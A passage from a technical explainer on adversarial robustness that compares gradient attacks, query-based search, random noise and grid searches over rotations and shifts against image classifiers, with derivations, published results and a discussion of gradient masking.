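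RobTest also has a gradient-based mode, but Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because gradients brought no advantage in a pilot. The pilot used gradients only to decide which words to change. It estimated each word's importance with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. Masking words already gives an attacker a similar ranking, so gradients may have had little to add. The pilot didn't test attacks such as HotFlip, which also use gradients to choose the replacement, and its result doesn't apply to PGD attacks on images.

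## Why do gradient attacks find errors in image classifiers that rules miss?

A gradient attack changes every pixel value in the direction that increases the classifier's error. A fixed rule doesn't use these directions, so about half of its changes reduce the error instead, and most of the effects cancel out. The difference in effect between the two attacks is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier.

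### The gap for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each of the image's d numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Suppose a positive score gives the correct label, so an attack has to push the score below zero. A perturbation r changes the score by w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d, and each rᵢ must stay between −ε and ε.

With random signs, each term is either +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ|, with equal probability, so the average effect is zero. The variances of the terms add up to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²). The square root of this sum is the typical size of the shift:

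ε · √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂.

The gradient of the score is w itself. An attacker who has it can lower every number with a positive weight by ε and raise every number with a negative weight by ε. All the terms then pull the same way, and the score falls by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

No other change within the budget can do more, because every term is already at its limit.

If all the weights have the same size a, the 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is d · a and the 2-norm ‖w‖₂ is √d · a, so the gradient's sign changes the output √d times as much as random signs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal. It is about 310 if they follow a bell curve, and it would be 1 if only one number in the image mattered.

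Suppose every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, the score is 30, and ε is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Random signs typically shift the score by about 3, while the gradient's signs lower it by 1,204. The gradient attack would succeed even with an ε of 0.2.

Trying more random patterns hardly helps. The best of 10,000 would lower the score by about 12, and the best of a million by about 15, which is only 1.3% of the drop the gradient produces.

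### From linear classifiers to neural networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already related the two kinds of robustness for linear classifiers and compared them on real data. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers. They also analyzed cases between purely random noise and freely chosen perturbations.

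They measure a perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let r* be the shortest perturbation that changes the label. An attacker restricted to a random subspace of dimension m can mix m random patterns in any proportions and pick the best mixture. With m = 1, the attacker can only make one random pattern stronger or weaker, and with m = d there is no restriction.

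For a linear classifier, the argument goes as follows:

1. Only the part of w that lies within the subspace can help the attacker.
2. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace has the same effect on its length, statistically, as keeping the first m coordinates of a randomly turned vector.
3. If that vector has length 1, its d squared coordinates add up to 1, so m of them add up to m/d on average. The projection therefore keeps about √(m/d) of the length of w.
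4. A step within the subspace changes the score by only that fraction of what the best possible step would, so the attacker has to go further by the inverse factor.

The shortest successful perturbation in the subspace is therefore about

√(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, an attacker limited to one random pattern needs a perturbation 388 times as long as the shortest one that causes an error. The factor is 123 with ten random patterns, and 10 if the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions. A perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one can still be hard to see.

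The theorem also bounds how far the factor for a particular subspace can be from this estimate. At the setting Fawzi and colleagues plot, the true factor is within about 15% of √(d/m) once m reaches 250. For a single random direction, the same formulas allow a factor anywhere from about 0.3 to 33 times √d, because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary between two classes.

A neural network's boundaries are curved, and a long random step could meet them much earlier or later than a flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature κ by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. At the most sharply bent point, the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it has radius 1/κ. For large m, their condition is roughly

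κ · ‖r‖₂ ≤ 0.2 · m/d,

where ‖r‖₂ is the distance to the boundary in question. The factor then stays between roughly 0.9 and 1.45 times √(d/m). For m equal to 1% of d, the radius has to be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary, which is a demanding condition. It applies only to boundaries between the original class and others nearby, and it permits sharp corners where several classes meet.

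κ is hard to measure in so many dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks and found the boundaries nearly flat away from such corners, though a slice can miss a bend in another direction. In another experiment, they tested the prediction directly. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the shortest successful perturbation they could find in a random subspace with the shortest one overall. The table gives the average factor for three of the networks, calculated from their results.

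| Share of dimensions available | Predicted factor | LeNet, handwritten digits | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 |

The agreement is close even though the networks are far from linear. But the smallest subspaces tested still had 1% of the dimensions, about 1,500 for an ImageNet picture, so we can't infer much from the table about an attack with only a few parameters.

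### What a search with few parameters can miss

Suppose anyway that a rule with four parameters searched a random four-dimensional subspace of the 268,203 numbers that Inception v3 takes as input. The shortest perturbation it could find that causes an error would be about √(268,203/4) ≈ 259 times as long as the shortest one overall. More searching would not help, because the shorter perturbations lie outside the patterns the rule can make. The Perlin search described earlier seems to have reached such a limit, since it gained almost nothing from ten times as many queries.

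Perlin noise still does far better than the estimated factor of 259 would suggest, for two reasons. Changing a wavelength produces a new pattern rather than a new mixture of four old ones, so the patterns spread over many more than four dimensions. More importantly, the estimate assumes that the subspace is unrelated to the network. A single pattern that happened to match w exactly would need no extra length, even with m = 1.

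*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much an attacker gains by partly matching the gradient. Suppose the gradient is constant within each square of h × h pixels and has magnitude a. If the attacker picks a random sign for every pixel, most of the effects within a square cancel, leaving a shift of about ε · h · a. Picking one random sign for the whole square gives a shift of ε · h² · a, which is h times as large. The attacker still doesn't know which sign is right for each square, but the effects within a square no longer cancel. With squares of 8 × 8 pixels, the gradient's advantage over random noise would shrink from a factor of 388 to about 49.

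This relies on gradients being roughly constant over small regions, which researchers have often observed, though it holds only approximately. If the gradient alternated in sign like a chessboard, a 2 × 2 square of constant sign would have no effect. The same reasoning applies to stripes and waves that match a network's learned filters, which the random estimate doesn't take into account.

Structure unrelated to the network shouldn't help in this way. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". They had one dimension available for every 228 in the image, so the estimate gives a factor of about 15. The message was invisible, and the network labelled the picture "pineapple". An optimizer chose the strength of each word, however, so this was not a fixed rule. Random strengths would presumably have been much less effective.

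### How PGD uses the gradient

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so one step is enough to find the best perturbation. A network's gradient changes as the image changes, and PGD therefore recalculates it after every step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the update, which for a per-pixel budget is

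xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, L is the loss, η is the step size, and P moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The table shows one step for three numbers in an image, with ε = 8 and η = 2.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 60 | 250 |
| Value before the step | 127 | 57 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.003 | −0.050 | 0.0002 |
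| Value after adding ±2 | 129 | 55 | 256 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 52 to 68 | 242 to 255 |
| New value | 128 | 55 | 255 |

The first number reaches the budget and the third reaches the limit for any pixel. If the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance, it rises by 0.003 × 1 + 0.050 × 2 + 0.0002 × 1 ≈ 0.103. Almost all of the increase comes from the second number, but the attack changes the others too because, under a per-pixel limit, changing one number doesn't reduce how much another can change.

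The step size matters more than you would expect from this simple formula. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer helps little. Their Auto-PGD attack starts with a step of 2ε to explore the allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if it has stopped finding images with a higher loss. After halving the step, it continues from the best image so far. It also carries over part of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

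### Searching without gradients

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses the model's scores but neither has nor estimates its gradients. On ImageNet it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each stripe's change in red, green and blue to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and give it a new random change of +ε or −ε in each colour.
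3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the lead of the correct label over the strongest wrong one, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels on a side to 3. The perturbation uses its full budget at every pixel except those already nearly black or white.

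Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the choice of squares by replacing them with scattered pixels. The next table gives the results on 1,000 images for an ordinary ResNet-50, with ε at about 13 out of 255. Every version started from the same kind of stripes and eventually fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly.

| Pixels changed together | Random signs | Average queries | Median queries |
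|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One for each pixel and colour | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One for each colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One for each pixel and colour | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for each colour | 73 | 11 |

Using squares made the search over five times as fast, which fits the calculation about gradients that are constant over small regions. But the search also succeeded every time with scattered pixels, whereas random signs chosen without querying the model barely affected Inception v3 in Co and colleagues' tests. Feedback from the model therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the pattern.

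Sometimes an attacker needs no feedback from the network. On VGG-16, the attack needed a median of one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. A fixed rule could add the same stripes without querying the network, and the search is needed only for images on which the stripes fail.

Square Attack falls between fixed rules and gradient attacks in how much information it gets from the model. A fixed rule uses none, while each Square Attack query shows whether one proposed change helped. A gradient gives the best direction for all 150,528 numbers at once and takes about as much computation as three queries. In the linear example, an attacker without the gradient could find the sign of each weight by testing the numbers one by one, which would take up to 150,528 queries. If the weights were constant over squares of 8 × 8 pixels, there would be only 2,352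 signs to find. An adaptive search can therefore get close to the gradient's result when the model is regular enough, but it needs queries to gather the information.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a version of the attack with independent signs in each square approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The classifier may still be correct at that point. The proof also assumes a smooth function, ignores the perturbation budget, and doesn't cover the faster version with one sign per colour.

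### The measured gap at equal budgets

*PixelDefend* (2017) compared random noise with the basic iterative method, a close forerunner of PGD. The table gives its accuracy figures for two ResNets on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially with the same gradient attack.

| Training and attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random noise | 92% | 92% | 87% | 76% |
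| Ordinary, gradient attack | 92% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, random noise | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Adversarial, gradient attack | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |

A gradient attack with ε = 2 damaged the ordinary network far more than random noise with ε = 16 did. Testing the second network with random noise alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong with it, even at the largest budget. Gradient attacks have become stronger since 2017, so the 32% and 6% figures are probably too high.

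Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise between training for the average case and training for the worst case. They train networks to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them, because protecting against the worst case can reduce ordinary accuracy and takes much more computation.

Croce and Hein provide a better comparison between gradients and adaptive search. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a gradient attack called FAB that seeks the smallest successful change, and Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries. It counts an image as an error if any of the four succeeds. The table shows accuracy for four adversarially trained networks. The last column gives the share of AutoAttack's successes that Square Attack found by itself, excluding images the network misclassified before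 any attack.

| Data and network | ε | No attack | Square Attack | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack | Share found by Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra unlabelled images | 8/255 | 89.7% | 66.6% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, with pre-training | 8/255 | 59.2% | 34.3% | 33.0% | 28.4% | 81% |
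| ImageNet, standard adversarial training | 4/255 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 31.0% | 27.6% | 46% |

The Auto-PGD column shows the version that uses the ordinary loss. It ran for 100 steps, which take about as much computation as 300 queries. Square Attack could use up to 5,000 queries and still found fewer errors in all four cases. The two attacks had the same limit only on perturbation size, and giving them equal computation would probably have widened the gap.

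The gap is also much wider on ImageNet. This fits the theory, since √d is 388 for an ImageNet image and only 55 for a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 image. The number of categories seems a less likely explanation, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many as CIFAR-10 and Square Attack found a similar share of the errors on both. But this comparison includes only one ImageNet network, and its perturbation budget was half as large, so the evidence for an effect of image size is weak.

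Against networks without adversarial training, adaptive search finds nearly as many errors as gradient attacks do. With ε = 4/255 and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, with an average of 652 queries per success. On Inception v3, it failed on 5.4%. Errors are so common near ordinary images that an attacker who can see the model's scores and make enough queries can find them without a gradient. Adversarial training removes many of the easily found errors, and gradients then matter more for finding the rest.

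More recent networks are much harder to fool. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls this leaderboard the most widely used of its kind. The table compares ordinary networks with the highest-ranked models in RobustBench's collection.

| Data and network | ε | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
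| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, highest-ranked | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network loses 20 percentage points of accuracy to perturbations that most people would barely notice. On ImageNet, the highest-ranked network is also more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images, but it has a newer architecture, so this doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of accuracy. VanillaBench finds that recent robust networks have come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unaltered images, though a substantial gap remains on CIFAR-100.

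All of these accuracies are upper bounds, and RobustBench accepts lower figures from attacks adapted to a particular model. The record may already have risen. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, measured an accuracy of 74.1% for the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network and raised it to 76.4% by changing how the network makes its final decision. The new design makes gradients unreliable, so Wang also attacked it through substitute models and with Square Attack. Wang notes that attacks without gradients are usually less effective against conventional networks and matter most when gradients are unreliable.

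### Why targeted errors widen the gap

So far any wrong label has counted as a success. Forcing one particular label is harder, especially with random noise. Suppose that the nearest boundary lies one unit from the image and the boundary with the target class lies three units away. A gradient attack on a linear classifier then has to move the image three units instead of one. Moving in a random direction typically takes about 1,164 units instead of 388, and the image will probably have crossed into some other class long before that. The random distance is still about 388 times the gradient distance, but a rule with a fixed budget has almost no chance of reaching the target class. Perlin noise, which rarely pushed many images towards the same label, had this problem too.

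Adaptive search can still reach the target, but it needs many more queries. On Inception v3, with ε at about 13 out of 255, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries to produce any error and 4,584 to produce a randomly chosen one. The median rose from 24 queries to 2,859. Square Attack succeeded on every image in the targeted test, though with a limit of 100,000 queries instead of 10,000. The bandit attack's average rose from 957 queries to 25,341, and it failed on 7.5% of the images in the targeted test.

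A gradient attack can target a particular label just by changing the loss to reward that label instead of penalizing the correct one. The new gradient immediately gives a direction for every pixel. This takes so little work that gradient attacks often target particular labels even when any error will do. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted version of Auto-PGD, restarted five times, with one that tried the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. The ImageNet network in their comparison had 32.0% accuracy under the untargeted version and 27.7% under the targeted one. The targeted version did better in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

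## When do simple rules beat gradient attacks?

Gradient attacks have an advantage largely because they can change many values at once. An attacker who controls only two or three values gains much less from a gradient, and may do better by trying a list of settings. The clearest evidence comes from attacks that rotate and shift images.

### Rotating and shifting an image

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers by rotating each image around its centre and then moving it sideways and up or down. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

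u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv,

where θ is the angle and δu and δv are the two shifts. With an angle of 30 degrees and shifts of 3 and −2, for instance, the pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 3). Since this falls between pixels, the program blends the values of neighbouring pixels according to how close they are. The blending also makes the loss differentiable with respect to the angle and the shifts, so a gradient attack is possible.

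The angle could be at most 30 degrees in either direction, and each shift at most about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. Black pixels filled the empty corners. A person would usually recognize the altered image, but the change would exceed almost any per-pixel limit, because moving an edge by one pixel can turn a dark pixel bright.

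Engstrom and colleagues searched for harmful settings in three ways:

- **Gradient steps.** The attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of PGD. The gradient has only three numbers, one for each parameter. The step size is 1% of each parameter's range, so 200 full steps in one direction would cross the range twice.
- **Ten random tries.** The attack draws ten settings at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
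- **A grid.** The attack tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 settings. The angles are two degrees apart.

The random tries and the grid need only the model's predicted labels, while the gradient steps need its parameters. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each search and under a single random setting. Compute is measured in forward passes per image, with a backward pass counted as two.

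| Search | Cost | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 600 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | up to 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random tries found more errors than the gradient steps on all three datasets, with a sixtieth of the computation. The grid found far more errors than the gradient steps, with at most about 30% more computation.

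On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient steps seem to have achieved almost nothing. The attack starts from a random setting, and one random setting left accuracy at about the same level as the full attack did. The 200 steps clearly improved on the starting point only on MNIST.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts, and combining them reduced it much further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2% under a grid of shifts alone, 24.7% under a grid of rotations alone, and 2.8% under both together. The loss of image content at the edges doesn't explain the drop. When Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, the grid still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

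Ten random tries can work well because many images have plenty of harmful settings. For most images, the classifiers were wrong at only a small share of the grid points, but for a sizeable minority they were wrong at 20% or more. If a fifth of all settings cause an error, ten random draws have an 89% chance of including one of them. If only one setting in a hundred does, the chance is about 10%, and searching the whole grid becomes worth the extra computation.

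The gradient attack did badly here because it could change the image only through an angle and two shifts. Small pixel changes can bring an ordinary CIFAR-10 network down to 0% accuracy, as AutoAttack shows, so these results don't mean that rotations are a stronger attack than changing pixels.

### Why the gradient steps get stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on a few images against the rotation angle and the sideways shift. The surfaces had many local maxima, most of them too low to produce an error. The MNIST surfaces had fewer local maxima, but they had large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction.

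Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph only when it is rotated by between 17 and 22 degrees, and the loss also has a small peak at −8 degrees. A gradient attack that starts at −5 degrees climbs the small peak and stays there. A grid search with steps of two degrees tries 18, 20 and 22 degrees regardless of the loss at other angles, so it finds the error. Real images often have separate peaks like these, since the angles that fooled the ImageNet classifiers tended to fall in several separate ranges.

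The loss also has many local maxima when an attacker can change every pixel, but earlier experiments found that these reach similarly high values, so it matters little which one PGD finds. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that poor maxima are such an obstacle here because there are so few parameters. One plausible reason is that an attack with only three directions can easily reach a point where none of them increases the loss, while an attack with 150,528 can almost always find one that does.

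The shape of the loss also depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD attacks on pixels, one random setting reduced accuracy to 58.3% and the gradient steps reduced it to 33.2%, so the gradient helped. But trying ten random settings reduced accuracy further, to 19.4%, and the grid reduced it to 6.0%.

### How far a grid can go

With only three parameters to vary, an attacker can search almost exhaustively. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also tried a grid of 7,500 settings and found accuracy only slightly lower than with 775. The smaller grid therefore seems to estimate worst-case accuracy well for these rotations and shifts.

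The same method is impractical for pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and allowing two values for each gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, possible images. With 775 tries, an attacker could test every combination for only nine of those numbers.

Even a few more parameters greatly increase the number of settings in a grid. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) added shear, which slants the image, and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. With five values for each of these three parameters, the 775 settings would become 96,875. The paper instead used evolution strategies, which sample new settings around the best one found so far. In the simplest version, the search widens after a success and narrows after a failure.

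Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, use a search that adapts the grid to the image. It divides the range of settings into boxes, queries the model at the centre of each, and splits the most promising boxes into thirds, using the model's scores but no gradients. If the model's output can't change faster than some fixed rate, the search will eventually get close to the worst setting, because it keeps splitting even the unpromising boxes. In the worst case it needs as many queries as a full grid, but for ResNet-50 it usually took a few seconds per image.

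Testing a grid of settings can't rule out errors between them. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calculates limits on the value each pixel can take over a whole range of rotations, scalings, shears and shifts. A verifier can then try to prove that no setting in the range causes an error. The method settled up to 32% more test cases than earlier ones, though only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

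Newer networks still struggle with such changes. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, and found that those with more parameters tended to be more robust. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) still describes convolutional networks as surprisingly sensitive to small transformations unless they are designed to handle them. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examines similar weaknesses in vision-language models, partly by comparing their internal features before and after a rotation.

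### Training against rotations and shifts

An obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. They estimate that the worst-of-10 method makes training take about six times as long.

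They also tried voting, which needs no change to training. The system makes several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size. It then classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the grid.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3%, 26.0% | 92.6%, 2.8% | 76.0%, 31.4% |
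| Random rotations and shifts | 99.5%, 95.8% | 90.0%, 58.9% | 66.0%, 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 99.5%, 97.3% | 91.3%, 69.2% | 76.1%, 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 99.4%, 97.0% | 93.4%, 77.3% | 74.9%, 56.5% |

Training on randomly perturbed images nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on a single random setting from 63.4% to 68.6% but barely changed accuracy under the grid attack. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten percentage points. Training on the worst of ten settings improved ImageNet accuracy under the grid attack by 21 points without that loss.

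Voting helped little without better training. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under the grid only from 2.8% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%, presumably because the network also misclassified many of the copies. When voting was combined with worst-of-10 training on a slightly wider range of rotations and shifts, accuracy under the grid reached 81.5%.

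Training a network against pixel attacks didn't protect it from rotations. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified only 1.2% of images correctly under a grid search over rotations and shifts, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD on the pixels with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

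Yang and colleagues improved the training further by penalizing differences between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the remaining errors under the worst transformation by about a fifth, with no extra computation. The method also outperformed architectures designed to handle rotations.

### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks can also fail on pixels, where they normally do well. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the network. Changing a value from 113 to 115 then has no effect, because both become 112. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing 119 to 121 moves the rounded value from 112 to 128, so small changes can still cause errors. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients are uninformative although errors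 exist nearby.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. Their redesigned attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's own paper had set. They describe three ways in which a defence can mask gradients, with a remedy for each:

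- Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. If this step returns almost the same image it received, the attacker can run it as normal but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient.
- Others change the image or the network at random for every query, so that one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws.
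- A third kind processes the image through a long loop, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can describe the image by a different set of variables that avoids differentiating through the loop.

Testing a defence only with ordinary PGD may not reveal any of this, so Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. A single gradient step may work better than many. A larger budget may fail to raise the success rate. An attack with an unlimited budget may still fail on some images, even though it could replace each image with a different one. Attacks that don't use gradients may do better than attacks that do, and random sampling may find errors where gradient attacks find none.

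These last two signs matter because an attacker who has the gradient can also use attacks that don't need it. If random noise fools a model on images where PGD fails, PGD has missed errors, and the accuracy measured with it is too high.

### Using rules to check a gradient attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying at least one attack that uses only scores and one that uses only labels, and in some cases at least 10,000 samples of random noise per image. Gradient attacks should outperform these attacks on nearly every image as well as on average, since PGD may succeed more often overall and still miss many images on which random noise works.

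They also suggest random rotations and shifts for any defence meant to make a model robust in general. Masking can't hide errors from a brute-force search, which never uses a gradient. But if a defence is meant only to withstand small pixel changes, errors under rotation don't show that PGD has missed anything, because a check on PGD has to use the same perturbation budget.

A check that finds nothing is weak evidence, because random noise causes few errors even in models that PGD fools easily. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about the five warning signs in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence didn't mask gradients, but the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network.

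Signs of gradient masking can also appear in undefended models. In the rotation experiments, ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps on ordinary networks whose pixel gradients work well. The gradient search was therefore a poor way to measure robustness to rotation, but this doesn't mean the networks' gradients were masked.

### Two cases in which PGD missed errors

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, attacked an MNIST network trained to resist changes with a per-pixel limit, but they limited the perturbation's length instead. With a length of at most 2, the network kept 81.2% accuracy against PGD from one random start, 53.6% against PGD from 10,000 starts of 40 steps each, and 3.2% against their own attack.

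One attack relies on the fact that many networks are linear within small regions of the space of possible images. Within one region, a solver can search for the smallest change that causes an error without following the gradient of the loss. The attack then picks another region at random near the best image so far and repeats the search, for up to 500 regions from each of five starting points.

This attack needs full access to the network, so it isn't rule-based, and it is slow. On a CIFAR-10 network it took 150 hours for 500 images, compared with 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 starts at one budget. It also had little advantage on CIFAR-10, where the best gradient attack did slightly better on average. Still, the MNIST result shows that running the same gradient attack thousands of times doesn't guarantee a reliable measurement.

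A more recent case comes from Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label, partly at random, and is rewarded if it is right. Under PGD, a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for the same network with ordinary training. The attack could change the image by a Euclidean length of up to 7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every number in the image by about 32 out of 255, four times the usual per-value limit for CIFAR-10, gives the same length.

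Several of their results point to masking. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the network's accuracy only from 71.2% to 69.1%. In another test, perturbations computed from the network's own gradients lowered its accuracy to 48.8%, while those transferred from the ordinary network lowered it to 8.3%. PGD was therefore missing errors when it used the network's own gradients. To find out why, Zou and colleagues compared the directions of successive gradients. On the ordinary network they were similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8. On the other network the cosine fell to around −0.2, so the steps partly cancelled out.

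A small change to PGD removed most of the advantage. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, PGD uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, and the two networks kept 15.8% and 13.4% accuracy against it. Auto-PGD left them with 16.7% and 15.4%. The Auto-PGD figures aren't directly comparable with the 55.8% under plain PGD. The budgets probably differed, since otherwise Auto-PGD would have been much weaker than plain PGD against the ordinary network.

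The only gradient-free attack in the study was Square Attack, which ran last in AutoAttack's sequence. It lowered the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning from 13.7% to 12.0%. The results appear to be cumulative, so this drop reflects the errors Square Attack added to those already found, not how well it would have done alone. Zou and colleagues did not test fixed rules such as random noise or rotation. Their evidence of masking comes from the transferred images and the better gradient attacks.

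Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the errors, but argue that it can strengthen other defences. When it was combined with adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack suite was 32.4%, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only about one point, and an attack designed for these networks might reduce it further.

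### When rules win, and whether gradients can catch up

Simple rules are most likely to beat gradient attacks when a few parameters describe every allowed change, so that an attacker can try most of the settings. Rules also do well when harmful settings are common enough for random draws to hit one, and when the gradient is missing, noisy or leads to poor local maxima. Spreading the attempts widely can also help, as RobTest's worst-case results for random typos suggest.

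The main objection is that a rule may win only because the gradient attack was badly chosen. The history of masked defences supports this, since redesigned gradient attacks closed most of the gap. The objection also applies to part of the rotation study, where the gradient attack had one random start and the random search had ten. For the same computation, an attacker could run 20 gradient steps from each of ten starts. If the attack also checked the starting points, it would do at least as well as the same ten random tries.

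It would be harder for a gradient attack to match the grid search. An attacker could start the gradient steps from the best grid points and look for errors between them, but the grid search would already have found most of the errors. Testing 7,500 settings instead of 775 makes little difference, which suggests that few errors would be left to find.

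## How do rules compare with gradient-guided and learned attacks on language models?

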